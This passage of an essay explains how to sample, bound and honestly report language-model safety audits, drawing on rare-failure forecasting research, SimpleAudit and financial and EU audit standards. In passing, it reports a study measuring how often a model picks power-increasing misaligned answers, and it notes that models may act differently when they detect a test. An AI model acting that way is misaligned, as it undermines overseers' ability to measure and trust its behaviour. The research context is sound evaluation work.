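The rule of three should not be applied to the whole sample, because it assumes independent responses and these cluster by configuration (the source of the design effect). Applied to all 12,000 responses, it would put the failure rate below 3/12,000, or 0.025%. Yet the results are compatible with 16 configurations that always fail and 1,424 that never do, an average failure rate of 1.1%, which is about 44 times as high.

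### Why hand-picked configurations don't support these bounds

Each language has 120 configurations, so an auditor could also test 240 by covering all of English and Spanish, perhaps because the team can read both. If all 240 passed, any number of the 1,200 untested configurations could still be bad. The 4.4% calculated earlier does not apply here, because it is the chance of an unlucky random draw and this auditor did not choose configurations at random.

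The rule of three would still hold for each English or Spanish configuration, provided the auditor drew its items at random, but it would not apply to the other ten languages. The rule also fails for tested configurations if someone picks them by their results. Suppose every configuration in the grid fails 10% of the time. If the auditor tested all 1,440 with 50 responses each, about seven would show no failures by chance. If a developer published only those seven, each with an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate, every bound would be below the true rate.

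### Rare failures grow with use

Random samples easily miss rare failures, as the earlier example of a dangerous dose showed. If a model fails on average once in 100,000 responses, an audit of 12,000 responses has an 89% chance of including no failures, although a million uses would produce about ten.

To show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 responses with no failures, which is more than the full grid of 288,000. Generating them would cost about $4,200 at the prices given earlier for short conversations, so this is feasible where an automated judge is good enough. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would cost about $420,000, and the responses would still have to be independent.

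Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from far fewer tests. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will probably pass a single test, but it is still riskier than one with a probability of 0.0001%. The method uses these differences:

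1. Draw some hundreds of queries from the same source as future use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert each p into the score −log(−log p) and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the Gumbel pattern. Under that assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

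For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. With natural logarithms, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the probability will be 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

### How good the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues first tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results from sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler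 method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Another experiment, closer to the problem of integrator prompts, used 100,000 model-written system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. For each prompt, the researchers measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that would increase its own power. In some test sets, no prompt raised this probability above 50%. The researchers used these sets to forecast how common prompts that did so would be in the larger set. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice and written by a model, so the researchers warn that the answers may not reflect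 behaviour in open conversation.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A new version of the model would also break the assumption, as would a model that answers differently when a message looks like a test.

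The hypothetical auditor, whose 12,000 tests all passed, would estimate every elicitation probability as zero, leaving the method nothing to extrapolate. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by using the model's exact probability of producing one specific harmful output, which takes a single calculation per query. A developer can do the same, but many interfaces do not give outsiders these probabilities. The forecasts also come without intervals. They could help a developer decide which risks to investigate before release, but errors of ten- or fiftyfold make them a poor basis for a published failure rate.

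### Scores that hold only under fixed conditions

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) present SimpleAudit, an open-source tool for comparing models in settings that have no labelled safety test, such as Norwegian public services. A probing model writes the user's messages, the model under test replies over several turns, and a judge model rates how serious any failure is. Gautam and colleagues hold that a score is valid only for the scenario pack (the set of test situations), grading rules, probing model, judge, sampling settings and number of reruns that produced it. If any of these changes, they treat the audit as a new instrument whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

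Their data support much of this caution. The model under test had the largest effect on scores (partial eta squared 0.52), but the probing model (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also mattered. For safe models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while an average of nine runs was within a point of it. The choice of pack could matter even more. Qwen3.5 9B beat Gemma 3 12B by about 4 points on Norwegian packs and about 55 on English ones, although the packs also covered different subjects.

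The smallest judge passed, or rated as minor, 44% of the cases that GPT-5 considered serious. Two larger judges did so in about 10% of cases, and GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings in 4%. GPT-5 is not a perfect standard, but misses on this scale would change the bounds for the clean audit:

| Share of failures that the judge misses | Bad configurations, at most | Failure rate in one tested configuration, at most |
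|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 of 1,440 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 18 of 1,440 | 6.5% |
| 44% | 30 of 1,440 | 10.4% |

Gautam and colleagues want every report to name the pack, the settings and the models in all three roles, and to give evidence of stability and the measure of risk. It should also list what the score does not establish, such as universal safety or legal compliance.

A SimpleAudit score applies only to the scenario pack that produced it, because experts write the scenarios rather than sampling them from a larger list. An auditor who draws items and configurations at random from lists can generalise the result to those full lists, but only for the grading rules and judge used in the audit.

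### What other auditors have to state

Financial auditors also draw conclusions about records they have not examined. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British version of the main standard, requires every unit in the population to have a chance of selection and the auditor to gather evidence that the population is complete. Results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, so if languages were the strata in a model audit, tests in English could not support a conclusion about Swahili.

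Two less obvious rules would also suit model audits. If an accountant cannot test a selected item, for example because the document is lost, and has no suitable alternative test, the item counts as an error. A model auditor could count timeouts as errors too, which would keep them in the results. The accountant may dismiss an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare cases, after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest. Under the same rule, a model auditor who found one dangerous dose could not dismiss it without more testing.

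The standard allows auditors to select samples by judgement, but it reserves the term "statistical sampling" for random selection evaluated with probability theory. The newer Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), keeps that definition. Accountants also distinguish sampling risk from the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for other reasons. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard, notes that an auditor may examine every transaction and still miss a serious error. A judge who misses failures creates this second kind of risk in a model audit.

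The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must do them, and it asks for more disclosure than ISA 530:

| Subject | ISA 530 (2009) | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Every unit has a chance of selection | Representative sample, chosen without the platform's interference |
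| Sample size | Large enough to make sampling risk acceptably low | The same aim, with a justification in the report |
| Acceptable error | Auditor sets a tolerable rate | Report gives a threshold, in words or numbers |
| Confidence | A reasonable basis for conclusions | "High but not absolute", or an explanation of why the auditor could not reach it |
| Margin of error | No requirement to publish one | Suggested as an example, not compulsory |

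The EU rules also require auditors to consider changes to the service during the audited period, personalisation, and groups such as minors. An auditor of language models would need to consider versions, integrator prompts and languages for the same reasons.

These rules will soon apply to at least part of ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a designated search engine on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the audits will cover its search function. It is not settled whether they will also cover ordinary chat, although Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The designation concerns ChatGPT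 itself, so the audit would not cover a pharmacy's own chat window.

The first platform audits suggest that disclosure rules alone are not enough. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the reports that 19 companies published in late 2024 and found little sign of broad empirical testing. EY, which audited Facebook, described inspecting "a submission" for one of the platform's obligations. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. FTI Consulting, which audited X, was more critical, documenting shortcomings in X's risk assessments. X then changed auditors. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that only one other company among the 19, AliExpress, did the same in the second round. This does not prove that X was punishing a critical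 auditor, but platforms choose their own auditors, and model developers who did so would also be tempted to replace critical ones.

### Rewriting "safe in 12 languages"

An auditor with the clean result, and a judge that misses 10% of failures, could publish this instead:

> Between 2 and 6 November 2026, the auditor drew 240 configurations at random from 1,440, which combine 12 languages, 40 integrator prompts and three dated snapshots of the model. The developer had drawn the 40 prompts at random from its October traffic. The auditor collected 50 responses from each sampled configuration to health questions drawn at random from a set of 200. The judge found no failures in the 12,000 responses, but in a separate check it missed 60 of 600 known failures. Allowing for such misses, at most 18 of the 1,440 configurations would show a failure in this test (95% confidence). Any one tested configuration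 could still fail in up to 6.5% of responses. These figures do not cover other languages, later versions or longer conversations.

The statement replaces "safe" with results on a particular set of questions. Readers should be able to inspect those questions and the judge's rule. The statement should also break down the 60 misses by language, since judges can be much weaker in some languages than in others.

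Even this statement does not show that the model passed in each of the 12 languages. Suppose the draw included 20 of Swahili's 120 configurations. Even with a perfect judge, 20 clean results are compatible with as many as 15 bad configurations in Swahili, or one in eight. So nearly all the bad configurations the audit allows for could be in one language. A claim about every language would need the minimum quotas described earlier.

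### Are such statements too hedged to be useful?

A busy official or a pharmacy manager may not read seven sentences of qualifications, and may reasonably suspect the auditor of avoiding blame. Some qualifications are written for that purpose. When EY declined to give any assurance about YouTube's algorithms, readers learned nothing about how well those algorithms worked.

The qualifications in the rewritten statement are different because they give numbers and conditions that people can use. A pharmacy manager can check whether the company's snapshot and languages were in the test. Another auditor can repeat the draw and might prove the claim wrong. "Safe in 12 languages" has no agreed meaning, so the developer could defend it after almost any failure.

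Conditional results can also inform a choice. Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two models that a Norwegian agency might run on its own computers. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6 points higher and had fewer critical failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%), but it had more critical failures in scenarios about language. The comparison holds only for 36 scenarios and one judge, but an agency could use it to decide what to investigate before buying.

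The objection is right about presentation. The auditor should lead with one sentence, such as "We found no failures in a random sample of 240 of the 1,440 configurations, but up to 18 could still fail the same test", and put the details directly below it. It also helps to agree before testing on the share of bad configurations that is acceptable, as accountants do with their tolerable rate. If the regulator had set a limit of 2%, the auditor could report that the model met it, because 18 of 1,440 is 1.25%. If the limit had been 1%, this audit would have been too small, and the auditor could have told the regulator in advance that about 290 configurations and 14,500 responses were needed.
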